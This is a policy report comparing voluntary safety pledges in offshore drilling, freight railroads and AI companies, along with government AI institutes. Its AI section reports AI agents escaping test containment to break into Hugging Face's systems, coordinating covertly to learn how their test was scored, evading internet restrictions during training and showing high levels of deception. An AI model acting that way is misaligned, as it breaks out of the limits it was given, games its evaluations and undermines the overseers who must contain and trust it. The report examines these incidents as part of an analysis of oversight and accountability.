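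The same caution applies to losses of well control, which numbered 24 in the first period and 18 in the second, including 14 in 2021–2023 and none in 2024. These figures don't show that wells became more dangerous, but they also don't support the idea that the center made blowouts less likely. Neither do falling injury rates, which are a poor guide to the risk of a disaster.

Even the improvement in injuries is smaller than it first appears. BSEE's broader injury rate fell by more than half from 2010 to 2024. But BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025) explains that the totals before 2018 counted some serious injuries twice, because some companies also included them in a category meant only for minor ones. The narrower measure in the table avoids most of this double counting.

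### How much credit the center deserves

Several changes that probably reduced accidents came from outside the center. The Interior Department issued the requirement to have a SEMS five months before the center existed. Extra inspectors and the removal of old platforms cut the number of platforms per BSEE inspector from about 44 in 2010 to 11 in 2024. The stricter rules for blowout preventers and the equipment for capping runaway wells also came from elsewhere.

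Holmes, the center's current director, wrote in 2025 that its program for sharing lessons from incidents had "led to measurable improvements in offshore safety performance." The national figures can't establish this, since members and non-members were subject to the same new rules. A better test would compare each company's accident rate before and after it joined, as researchers did with Responsible Care. Outsiders would find this difficult because the center's reports are anonymous. The strongest evidence for the center concerns the quality of audits, because BSEE could compare reports from before and after accreditation.

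### After the merger

The center belongs to API, so the 2026 merger of BSEE into the Marine Minerals Administration could not abolish it. Its official role in accrediting auditors, however, depends on federal regulations and BSEE's approval. The merger order left those regulations in force, so operators should still need auditors the center has accredited.

The merger may have more effect on how closely anyone checks the audits. By 2023, BSEE had still not built up its own group of accredited auditors. The new agency has far fewer staff than the two bureaus once had, so it will have trouble repeating many of the audits it doubts.

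## Railroad safety pledges after East Palestine and the stalled Railway Safety Act

American freight railroads, like offshore oil companies, responded to a disaster through their trade association. The railroads' promises were more specific, so it is easier to check whether they kept them.

### The derailment

On February 3, 2023, 38 cars of a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. Eleven carried hazardous materials, and some of the cars caught fire. Fortune (2023) reported that about half the town's residents had to leave because officials feared that five tank cars of vinyl chloride, a toxic and flammable gas used to make plastic, might explode. On February 6, contractors broke open the five cars and burned the chemical, which sent a huge black cloud over the town.

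The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, announced in June 2024 that a wheel bearing on a hopper car had overheated and failed. The train had passed three hot bearing detectors, which are trackside sensors that railroads use to find overheating bearings. The first two, 10 miles apart, measured the bearing at 38°F and then 103°F above air temperature. The third, 20 miles farther on, measured 253°F, according to The Spokesman-Review. The crew got no warning until the train reached the third detector, in East Palestine, according to NTSB's *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio*.

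Roll Call (2024) reported that the second detector sent only a non-critical alert to a monitoring desk away from the train. The NTSB thought the detector's reading was misleadingly low. A home security camera had already filmed fire under the car about 20 miles before it derailed.

The NTSB also found that burning the vinyl chloride had been unnecessary. The chemical's manufacturer had told Norfolk Southern's team that the reaction they feared was not happening, but the official in charge of the emergency never heard this. He based his decision on incomplete and misleading information from the railroad and its contractors.

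### What the railroads promised

On March 8, 2023, the Association of American Railroads (AAR) announced safety commitments by the seven Class I railroads, the largest freight railroads in North America. Two of them merged that April, leaving six. The table shows the main pledges in the AAR's *Freight Railroads Announce Key Safety Measures in Drive to Zero Accidents* (2023) and what the railroads did about them.

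| Pledge | What happened | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Space detectors 15 miles apart on average on key routes, adding about 1,000 | Hundreds installed by early 2024, with more planned | AAR |
| Stop and inspect any train with a bearing 170°F above air temperature | Industry rule from July 1, 2023 | AAR |
| Agree on recommendations for spotting trends across several detectors by March 31, 2023 | Industry rule on November 29, 2023 | AAR |
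| Train about 20,000 local first responders in 2023, and another 2,000 at a center in Colorado | Railroads "redoubled" their training efforts | AAR |
| Join the federal close-call reporting system, all seven companies | One had joined by the first anniversary, with a limited pilot | Federal Railroad Administration |

Most of this evidence comes from the railroads. Progressive Railroading reproduced the association's list of its progress, including the hundreds of detectors. Because the federal government didn't require or regulate detectors, its inspectors had no spacing rule to enforce. The training pledge is measured by attendance, which is easy to report but doesn't show whether the trainees would handle a chemical fire better.

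The two most prominent pledges, a 170°F threshold for bearing temperatures and an average spacing of 15 miles between detectors, might not have stopped the train at East Palestine. Norfolk Southern already used that threshold, and neither of the first two readings reached it. The gaps between the three detectors were 10 and 20 miles, so their average spacing already met the pledge. A new detector in the longer gap might have caught the bearing in time, but the pledge did not require one there. The spacing pledge did improve on the industry's previous voluntary standard for key routes, which allowed gaps of up to 40 miles. The temperature pledge also changed practice at other railroads, since the industry's earlier threshold was 200°F.

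The agreement on trends was more relevant to the accident, because the bearing had warmed by 65°F between the first two detectors without reaching the threshold for stopping the train. The railroads missed their March deadline by eight months. In that time Railinc, a data company owned by the AAR, compared 150 algorithms the railroads were using, according to Progressive Railroading. A shared algorithm can still miss a failing bearing if the detector underestimates its temperature.

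### Joining the close-call system

The Confidential Close Call Reporting System, or C3RS, lets railroad workers report dangerous events that could have caused an accident, such as a train passing a stop signal. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety, pays for it. NASA receives the reports and removes names. A peer review team from the railroad, the unions and the FRA then looks for causes and recommends changes. The railroad agrees not to discipline workers for what they report.

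The FRA began testing the close call reporting system in 2007 and made it a regular program in 2014, but the Class I railroads stayed out and relied on their own hotlines. After East Palestine, federal officials and unions pressed them to join, and all seven agreed, according to FreightWaves' *Class I railroads pledge to sign on to federal close call reporting*. The March announcement said they "are joining" and mentioned no conditions.

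Nearly a year later, no Class I railroad had started taking part in C3RS, the federal safety program. In January 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that Norfolk Southern would join a pilot for engineers and conductors in Atlanta; Elkhart, Indiana; and Roanoke, Virginia. Norfolk Southern was then the only Class I railroad to have joined the program, according to FreightWaves' *Norfolk Southern fulfills promise to join federal safety program C3RS*. Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg told the others to "back up their talk with action", according to Railway Age's *NS*. BNSF followed later that year with a pilot for its train dispatchers.

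The main dispute was about discipline. The railroads wanted the right to punish a worker who reported the same violation more than once in five years, and said that a similar aviation program allowed this. Unions replied that workers already avoided the companies' hotlines for fear of retribution. An AAR spokeswoman told Fortune (2024) that the railroads' commitment to "enhance and join" the system was unchanged. The railroads' concern was reasonable, since blanket immunity could protect someone who keeps making the same dangerous mistake, but they had promised to join before settling the issue and then used it as a reason not to join.

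The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) is the best independent evidence about how a Class I pilot worked. The Volpe Center, a Department of Transportation research center, carried out the evaluation and interviewed the review teams and safety managers during the first nine months. The evaluation doesn't name the railroad, but the three terminals, two unions and two occupations it describes match Norfolk Southern's pilot. The railroad's safety department took an active part, which is not always the case in the program.

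Workers did not trust the pilot, however. It was supposed to last 12 months, and the railroad had ended earlier safety initiatives after about a year. The FRA's original demonstration had run for five years, partly because trust takes time to build. The railroad later extended the pilot to about 18 months. Many reports contained too little detail to analyze easily. Staff had introduced the program to crews between jobs over two days, so anyone who was away missed the explanation.

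Each terminal also had its own review team, which knew the local tracks well but had little reason to think about the rest of the railroad. One team found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it at its own terminal. When the researchers asked, the team said other terminals probably had the same problem, but it had not recommended a wider correction. People involved in the pilot thought separate teams would be too expensive if the railroad expanded the program.

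As of July 2026, more than three years after the pledge, the FRA still described the railroad's future in the program as undecided. Seven companies had promised to join, and at least two had started pilots for some of their workers. This is some progress, but it hardly fulfills the pledge.

### What the regulator did

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) could act on some of the same problems without Congress. It issued *Safety Advisory 2023-01*, on detectors, on March 3, 2023, and supplemented it after another suspected bearing failure derailed a train in New Castle, Pennsylvania, on May 10. The advisory's recommendations are voluntary. In 2024 the NTSB asked the FRA to write binding standards for detectors and for how railroads respond to their warnings.

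In April 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration issued a binding rule requiring at least two crew members on most trains. The railroads opposed the rule. Unions still wanted Congress to put the requirement into a statute, which would be harder to undo.

The Railroad Safety Advisory Committee brought railroads, unions and regulators together to work out new standards. In August 2025 the Department of Transportation disbanded it along with 24 other committees. In January 2026 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that it would revive the committee with half as many members. According to WVXU's *Rep. Emilia Sykes introduces new railway safety bill*, union officials doubted that such a "skinny version" could balance the industry's influence. Sykes, an Ohio Democrat, introduced a bill to establish the committee by statute.

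### The Railway Safety Act

Ohio's senators, Democrat Sherrod Brown and Republican JD Vance, introduced the Railway Safety Act on March 1, 2023, a week before the railroads made their pledges. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it 16 to 11 on May 10, the day of the New Castle derailment, but the full Senate never voted on it. House Republican leaders wanted to wait for the NTSB's final report, and the bill expired with that Congress at the start of 2025.

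Senators from seven states introduced a new version of the Railway Safety Act in February 2026. Its main requirements are two-person crews, detectors every 15 miles, more thorough inspections, speed restrictions and stricter standards for a longer list of hazardous materials (WPXI, 2026). The House version would also make Class I railroads adopt confidential reporting, which they had promised three years earlier. Much of the bill would therefore write the pledges into law, although the crew and inspection requirements go well beyond them.

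The House Transportation Committee's leaders left the act out of the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion highway and rail bill released in May 2026. On May 19 President Trump urged the committee's Republicans to add it, and Vance, now vice president, made a similar appeal. The committee added it two days later by 54 votes to 11, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). The engineers' union, BLET, gave the count as 55 to 11. The committee then approved the whole bill by 62 to 2, according to its official record (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2026).

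The Railway Safety Act went no further. In July Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked senators to attach it either to the full highway bill or to a temporary extension of existing law. Ogozalek and Marquette (2026) report in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* that Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican chair of one of the committees involved, said she was leaning against attaching it to an extension. On September 2 Trump signed an extension of existing transport programs until December 11, according to Jeans-Gail (2026), in *Capitol Hill Passenger Rail News Roundup*.

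By early December the House still hadn't voted on the highway bill, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* called another extension the likely outcome. The bill will expire when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

### Crew size, cost and relevance

The railroads' best argument against requiring two-person crews is that three people were in the cab at East Palestine, so the requirement would not have prevented the accident. Sam Graves, the Republican who chaired the House committee, made this point during the May debate and added that "we don't need anybody in the cab", because dispatchers could run trains remotely. The MAHA Report's *Rail Safety Bill Clears Key Hurdle* quotes his remarks.

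Ian Jefferies, head of the AAR, told a House hearing in January 2025 that no data showed a crew-size rule made railroads safer, and that companies and unions should settle the matter by bargaining. Jared Cassity, a union official, replied that two-person crews prevent accidents every day but that nobody records the accidents they prevent. Progressive Railroading reported both statements in *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*. Cassity may be right, but without such records his claim is as hard to test as the railroads' position. Close-call reports could help settle the argument by showing how often a second crew member caught an error.

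After the committee vote, the Association of American Railroads (2026) complained of "extraneous mandates" that would raise costs and had little to do with the causes of accidents like East Palestine. That criticism is fair for the crew requirement but less so for the provisions on detectors and hazardous materials. The NTSB called failed bearings the most common mechanical cause of train accidents and noted that the East Palestine train had not counted as a "high hazard flammable train", despite the fires that followed.

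Supporters also argue that a law should address more than the last accident. The IAM Union (2026), which represents some railroad workers, blamed worsening safety on cost-cutting, understaffing and longer trains. Troy Nehls, the Texas Republican who led the House amendment, wanted to ban arbitrary time limits on inspections, since an inspector with too little time per car could miss a defect before the train leaves. Neither side offers a convincing estimate of how many accidents the bill would prevent or the cost per accident prevented.

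### What the accident figures measure

In March 2023 the AAR said that the hazardous materials accident rate had fallen by 78% since 2000 and mainline accidents by 44%. Its announcement gave no denominator for either figure. A rate could count accidents per million train-miles, per thousand carloads of chemicals or per ton-mile of freight, and one of these rates can fall while another rises.

Suppose railroads have 100 accidents in 50 million train-miles. They then switch to longer trains, carry the same freight the same distance in 40 million train-miles, and have 90 accidents.

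| Invented figures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 100 | 90 | −10% |
| Accidents per million train-miles | 2.00 | 2.25 | +12.5% |
| Accidents per ton-mile (before = 100) | 100 | 90 | −10% |

Moving freight could become safer even as each mile a train ran became more dangerous, so a railroad and a union could truthfully report opposite safety trends.

Supporters of the bill have used incomplete figures too. Nehls said that the NTSB had gone to the scene of 53 rail accidents since 2024, in which 17 people died and 10 were injured, and its rail investigations rose by 33% in 2025. These counts are not adjusted for rail traffic, and the NTSB has some choice about which accidents it investigates.

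Most railroad deaths have little to do with bearings or chemicals. Jefferies testified that nearly 2,200 collisions at road crossings killed more than 240 people in 2023. Nobody died in the East Palestine derailment. The case for both the pledges and the bill therefore depends mostly on preventing rare disasters, and annual death figures are a poor way to judge whether they do that.

A better test of the detector pledges would compare the number of derailments caused by overheated bearings per billion car-miles on key routes before and after 2023. Car-miles are a better measure than train-miles because a typical freight car has eight bearings, each of which can fail. A lower rate wouldn't prove that the new detectors were responsible, since railroads were also changing their alarm rules and retiring old equipment.

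### Why the bill stalled

The railroads connected their pledges to the prospect of new law. In the same announcement, the AAR warned against "policy actions taken reflexively", which it said could have unintended consequences, and praised the industry's record of going beyond federal requirements. This shows that the railroads hoped Congress would hold back, but not that the pledges caused it to do so.

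The pledges were well placed to forestall a law because every Class I railroad had joined. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programs reduced demand for a law most when all companies took part. But the unions kept campaigning, the Senate committee approved the bill two months after the pledges, and members of both parties later reintroduced it. The pledges may have given a few undecided senators a reason to wait, but it is hard to find any supporter of the law who stopped wanting it because of them.

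Lobbying and control of the committees seem more important. The railroads fought the bill, and Graves opposed the amendment as chairman. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican with his own bill on trains that block crossings, complained that the committee's chairman "fully supports the railroads", according to WCPO's *Ohio among top states for reported railroad blockages* (2026). When members finally voted on the Railway Safety Act, it got so many votes that most of the committee's Republicans must have supported it. Trump had endorsed it two days earlier, while seeking union support before the midterm elections, so the bill might not have passed in 2023 or 2024. Still, the vote shows that a chairman can keep a bill off the agenda even when a majority might be willing to approve it.

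After May 2026, the delay owed more to the legislative calendar. In the House, the highway bill still needed work from the tax-writing committee, and in the Senate, four committees had to write their own parts. Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026) quoted Sheldon Whitehouse, a senior Democrat, as saying in June that he saw "no signs of life" from three of the four Senate committees. Popular provisions such as parking for truck drivers stalled along with the rail measures. Putting the Railway Safety Act into a bill that Congress would eventually have to pass improved its chances but also tied it to other disputes over highway money. Capito's reluctance to add it to a shorter extension suggests that the rail provisions still faced some opposition of their own.

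Control of the committee will change in January. Rick Larsen, a Democrat who voted for the highway bill, is expected to replace Graves, who is leaving Congress. Nehls is also leaving, so the Railway Safety Act will lose both its leading Republican sponsor and its most powerful opponent in the House.

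## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

The leading AI companies made their first joint safety promises in 2023, before any accident on the scale of the East Palestine derailment had forced them to. They have made several more since, the latest after a summer in which some of their systems broke into other organizations' computers.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

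The companies promised to test their models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behavior, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Other commitments covered rewarding outsiders who find security flaws, marking AI-generated images and audio, and reporting what each model can and can't do safely. The last two, on research into social harms and on using AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, were so general that almost any large AI company could claim to be meeting them.

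The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released. The companies presented the commitments as a stopgap, saying they intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the commitments, said the administration had known that pledges alone would not be enough, so it followed up with an executive order (Sanger 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). President Trump revoked the order but left the commitments alone.

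Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point when its own published documents showed that it met the indicator:

score = indicators with sufficient public evidence ÷ 30

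The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The weakest area was model weight security, where the average was 17% and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. That commitment had three indicators, so the other five companies together must have earned about eight of 15 possible points.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Some companies also develop few models of their own. But the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so outsiders could judge companies only by these documents. The study also couldn't show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies earned the same credit for practices they would have adopted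 anyway.

The six highest-scoring companies, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes guidance on safety practices, funds research and helps its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Unlike the nuclear industry's institute, which inspects and grades power plants, it does not inspect or grade its members' laboratories. Membership probably doesn't explain the high scores, because the members are also among the largest developers and most were among the first to sign the commitments. Studies of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program faced the same kind of self-selection.

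### Safety frameworks after Seoul

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In its framework, a company names dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and explains how it will test for them and what protections it will add if a model has them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

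*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that twelve companies had published. It used 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Unlike Wang's study, which scored what companies did, it scored what they had promised to do. The scores were low, which Stelling and her colleagues thought might be natural for a young field measured against the standards of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They were more worried that the promises were too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do or tell afterward whether it had kept its word.

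Legislators have begun to base reporting requirements on these frameworks. Companies would then have to report on their commitments, though the law would not make vague ones more specific.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained one promise that outsiders could have checked, a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were not adequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewritten policy that took effect on February 24, 2026, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies instead on Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

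The argument for the change is that a company may accomplish little by stopping alone. If its competitors continue, the most advanced models will come from the developers least willing to stop, and the company that paused will have less influence over the industry's behavior. This argument is serious and applies to any pledge that one company makes by itself.

Critics saw the change as a sign that companies would not restrain themselves under pressure, and the newsletter Transformer headlined its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The new condition is weak because nobody has a significant lead in a close race, so a promise to pause would not apply when companies were most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic also judges the size of its own lead. The company needed nobody's permission to rewrite the policy, whereas a regulator can drop a binding rule only through a new rulemaking.

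### The Hugging Face attack

From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents (models that can use software tools and carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to contain them.

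METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to work out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Other companies had similar problems. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models running in test environments accessed outside systems without authorization, and Meta has also disclosed an incident.

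OpenAI announced in August that it had paused, for two weeks, part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and for the industry to coordinate its pace. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that commitment.

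On September 20 another OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and tool use by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. By September 28 it had also shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, and Sanger reports that it had shown high levels of deception.

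| Response | Cost to the company | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Weeks of delay in a close race | None reported; the companies announced them |
| Investigation of the July attack | Embarrassing detail about failed containment | METR and Redwood Research published their own reports |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Delayed or lost revenue | The missing release is visible, but the tests were internal |
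| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders would see confidential work | The evaluators would provide it |

The pauses and the shelved release are some of the best evidence that a voluntary response can be more than publicity, because a company doesn't lightly give up weeks of training or delay a product. But the companies decided when to stop and when they had fixed enough to start again. METR's report gave outsiders far more detail, though it could only explain a failure after it had happened. Embedded evaluators might catch the next failure earlier, but their value would depend on what they could see and whether they could publish it without the company's consent.

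### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The one-page text proposes four layers of controls and audits but includes no dates. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some dates, according to CNA (2026).

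| Layer | What each company should do | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended; keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a process by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
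| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them | Meet by January 31, 2027 |

The White House said that the companies "will aim" to hold the board meetings on time. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) adds that each company is due to produce plans for cybersecurity and biological risks by the end of the year, and that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum. No audit has a completion date, so a company could meet every target by the end of January without any outsider having examined its models.

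House Speaker Mike Johnson had spoken of "consequences" for companies that fell short (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), but the published accord contains none. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

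A former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies criticizes the pact's wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signers say they "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and the former official argues that a government lawyer would strike both words because nobody can prove that a company has broken such a promise. This is mostly right, but the pact ends with a firmer statement, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

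Accounts also differ on what the companies promised about outside oversight. Sanger describes a commitment to embed experts who could blow the whistle during development, which would go beyond the 2023 pledges. The wording quoted by The Western Journal mentions only an independent auditor or evaluator. An auditor who visits after a company has written its controls could miss much of what an evaluator working beside the developers would see. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised embedded evaluators, but the accord doesn't seem to extend that promise to the other four companies.

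### What the accord lacks

Self-regulation has had the most influence where members let outsiders inspect them and someone else could punish those who ignored the findings. So far, the accord has few of these features.

| Feature | Stronger self-regulation | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every company whose accident could harm the rest | Six companies |
| Inspection | Regular visits by outside experts using common standards | An auditor the company hires; no common standards yet |
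| Disclosure | At least the other members see the results | No duty to publish or share audit reports |
| Penalties | Embarrassment before peers, higher insurance costs, expulsion | None |
| Enforcement backstop | A regulator that can stop operations | No supervising agency |

Six companies are few enough to watch one another closely, which helped the nuclear operators. But no foreign developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, which both made the 2023 commitments and helped run the Frontier Model Forum. The text addresses companies "training and deploying" frontier models, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) points out that many more companies deploy these models than train them.

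The audits could still become useful. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* calls them the most interesting part of the document because managers would no longer be the only people judging their own controls. But the accord doesn't set auditor qualifications, independence rules or testing methods. An auditor who depends on the company for future work may hesitate to deliver a bad report, and a board committee that receives one can choose to delay fixing the problem. If the companies shared their reports with one another, executives with weak controls would at least have to explain themselves to competitors, whose reputations could also suffer from those weaknesses.

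Competition law makes it harder for AI companies to cooperate on safety commitments. The signers have agreed to meet regularly and write common standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Chemical makers faced a similar difficulty when they considered punishing companies that ignored Responsible Care.

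The closest thing to an enforcement mechanism is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It is investigating several AI companies over possible violations, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The accord itself has no penalty, but a company that falsely told the public it had working controls might be liable for deception. The vaguer the promise, the harder the case would be to prove, and the FTC can't bring a deception claim against a company that admits it has done nothing.

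Meta's choices suggest that enforcement affects what companies are willing to sign. In 2025 it was the only company to say it would not sign any part of the European Union's code of practice for AI. The blog post *the week in ai governance* explains that the code is voluntary but comes with a way to enforce it. A year later Meta signed the White House Accord. Meta may have disliked the European code for other reasons. xAI, for example, accepted its safety chapter but called other parts overreach, particularly those on copyright. Still, the contrast is a reason to be careful about treating the number of signatures as a measure of commitment.

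AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* raises a different objection, that the accord may favor its signers too much. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its four layers into law. If Congress did so, the largest companies would already comply, while smaller developers would have to pay for new teams, auditors and board committees. This is a real risk, but legislators could limit it by applying the rules only to the most capable models. The post also complains that the accord asks for less than the companies had publicly demanded, including embedded evaluators and binding federal oversight. On that view, the large companies' leniency toward themselves is a bigger problem than the demands their rules place on rivals.

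It is too early to know whether the accord has forestalled a law. In experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programs weakened demand for regulation most when the whole industry joined, but several large developers did not sign the accord. The six companies that did also signed soon after the hacking incidents. Skeptics such as Robin Jia, a computer scientist quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, cited those incidents as a reason to put less faith in self-policing.

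### Whether promises adapt faster than law

Supporters argue that AI changes too quickly for ordinary regulation. A rule prescribing every technical safeguard could be out of date within months, while a company can change its tests as soon as it finds a new danger. Wang and colleagues also note that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and apply the same measures in countries with different legal systems. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the accord was "far better than waiting years" for an international agreement that would probably never happen.

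The accord gives this argument some support. Within eleven weeks of the Hugging Face attack, six competitors had agreed in writing to keep their models from hacking other systems, and few legislatures could have passed a law in that time.

A law doesn't have to prescribe technical details. National Law Review suggests that a general requirement to have effective controls and independent tests would stay relevant much longer than instructions for building a model. A legislature could adopt such a flexible rule without making compliance voluntary. Engineers could update the tests while the duty to test stayed the same. Under a voluntary commitment, a company can change the duty as easily as the tests, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge.

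The accord's speed also looks less impressive when measured by when the companies act instead of when they agreed. They aim to hire auditors about five and a half months after the attack. The Interior Department issued its safety management rule roughly as long after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, although it had been working on the rule for years and gave companies another 13 months to comply. The AI companies may therefore have their first controls in place sooner than the oil companies did. As of December 4, 2026, however, the first deadline had not arrived, and the companies still had to agree on the standards the auditors would use.

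## Government AI institutes and task forces, and the AI laws passed alongside them

Some of the companies that signed the White House Accord in September 2026 had been letting government scientists test their models since 2024. In Britain and the United States, this testing is voluntary for companies. The European Union and several American states have passed laws that AI companies must follow.

### The British and American institutes

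Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that mostly develops technical standards. Neither legislature gave its institute the power to demand a model or stop a release.

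In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public results and left out other leading developers. The two institutes still published some results, including joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model late that year.

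In February 2025, British ministers renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They wanted it to focus on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and not to work on bias or free speech. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also told it to assess foreign models and to oppose foreign rules that he considered burdensome for American companies. Neither body gained legal power. The American center still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements, a process that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces to the Biden administration.

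In September 2026 Trump ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By mid-October the American center had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The US AI safety center's more serious problems concern staff and money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an AP report in La Nación, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Officials hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, leaving the head of the parent institute as acting director. The center also stopped publishing its safety research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

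The center's reporting line is changing too. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some observers think it could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money, while critics fear that political appointees will soften its findings to suit the industry. Both could happen, since testers who work near the president are more likely to reach him but are also easier for his staff to silence.

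In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish the center by order.

### The June 2026 order on testing before release

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, having called off the signing of an earlier version because he worried it would slow innovation. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set out a review with three steps:

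1. The National Security Agency develops classified tests of how well models can hack, and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

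The order says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service noted that the review could miss dangers if a major developer declined to take part, the definition was too narrow, or 30 days was too short.

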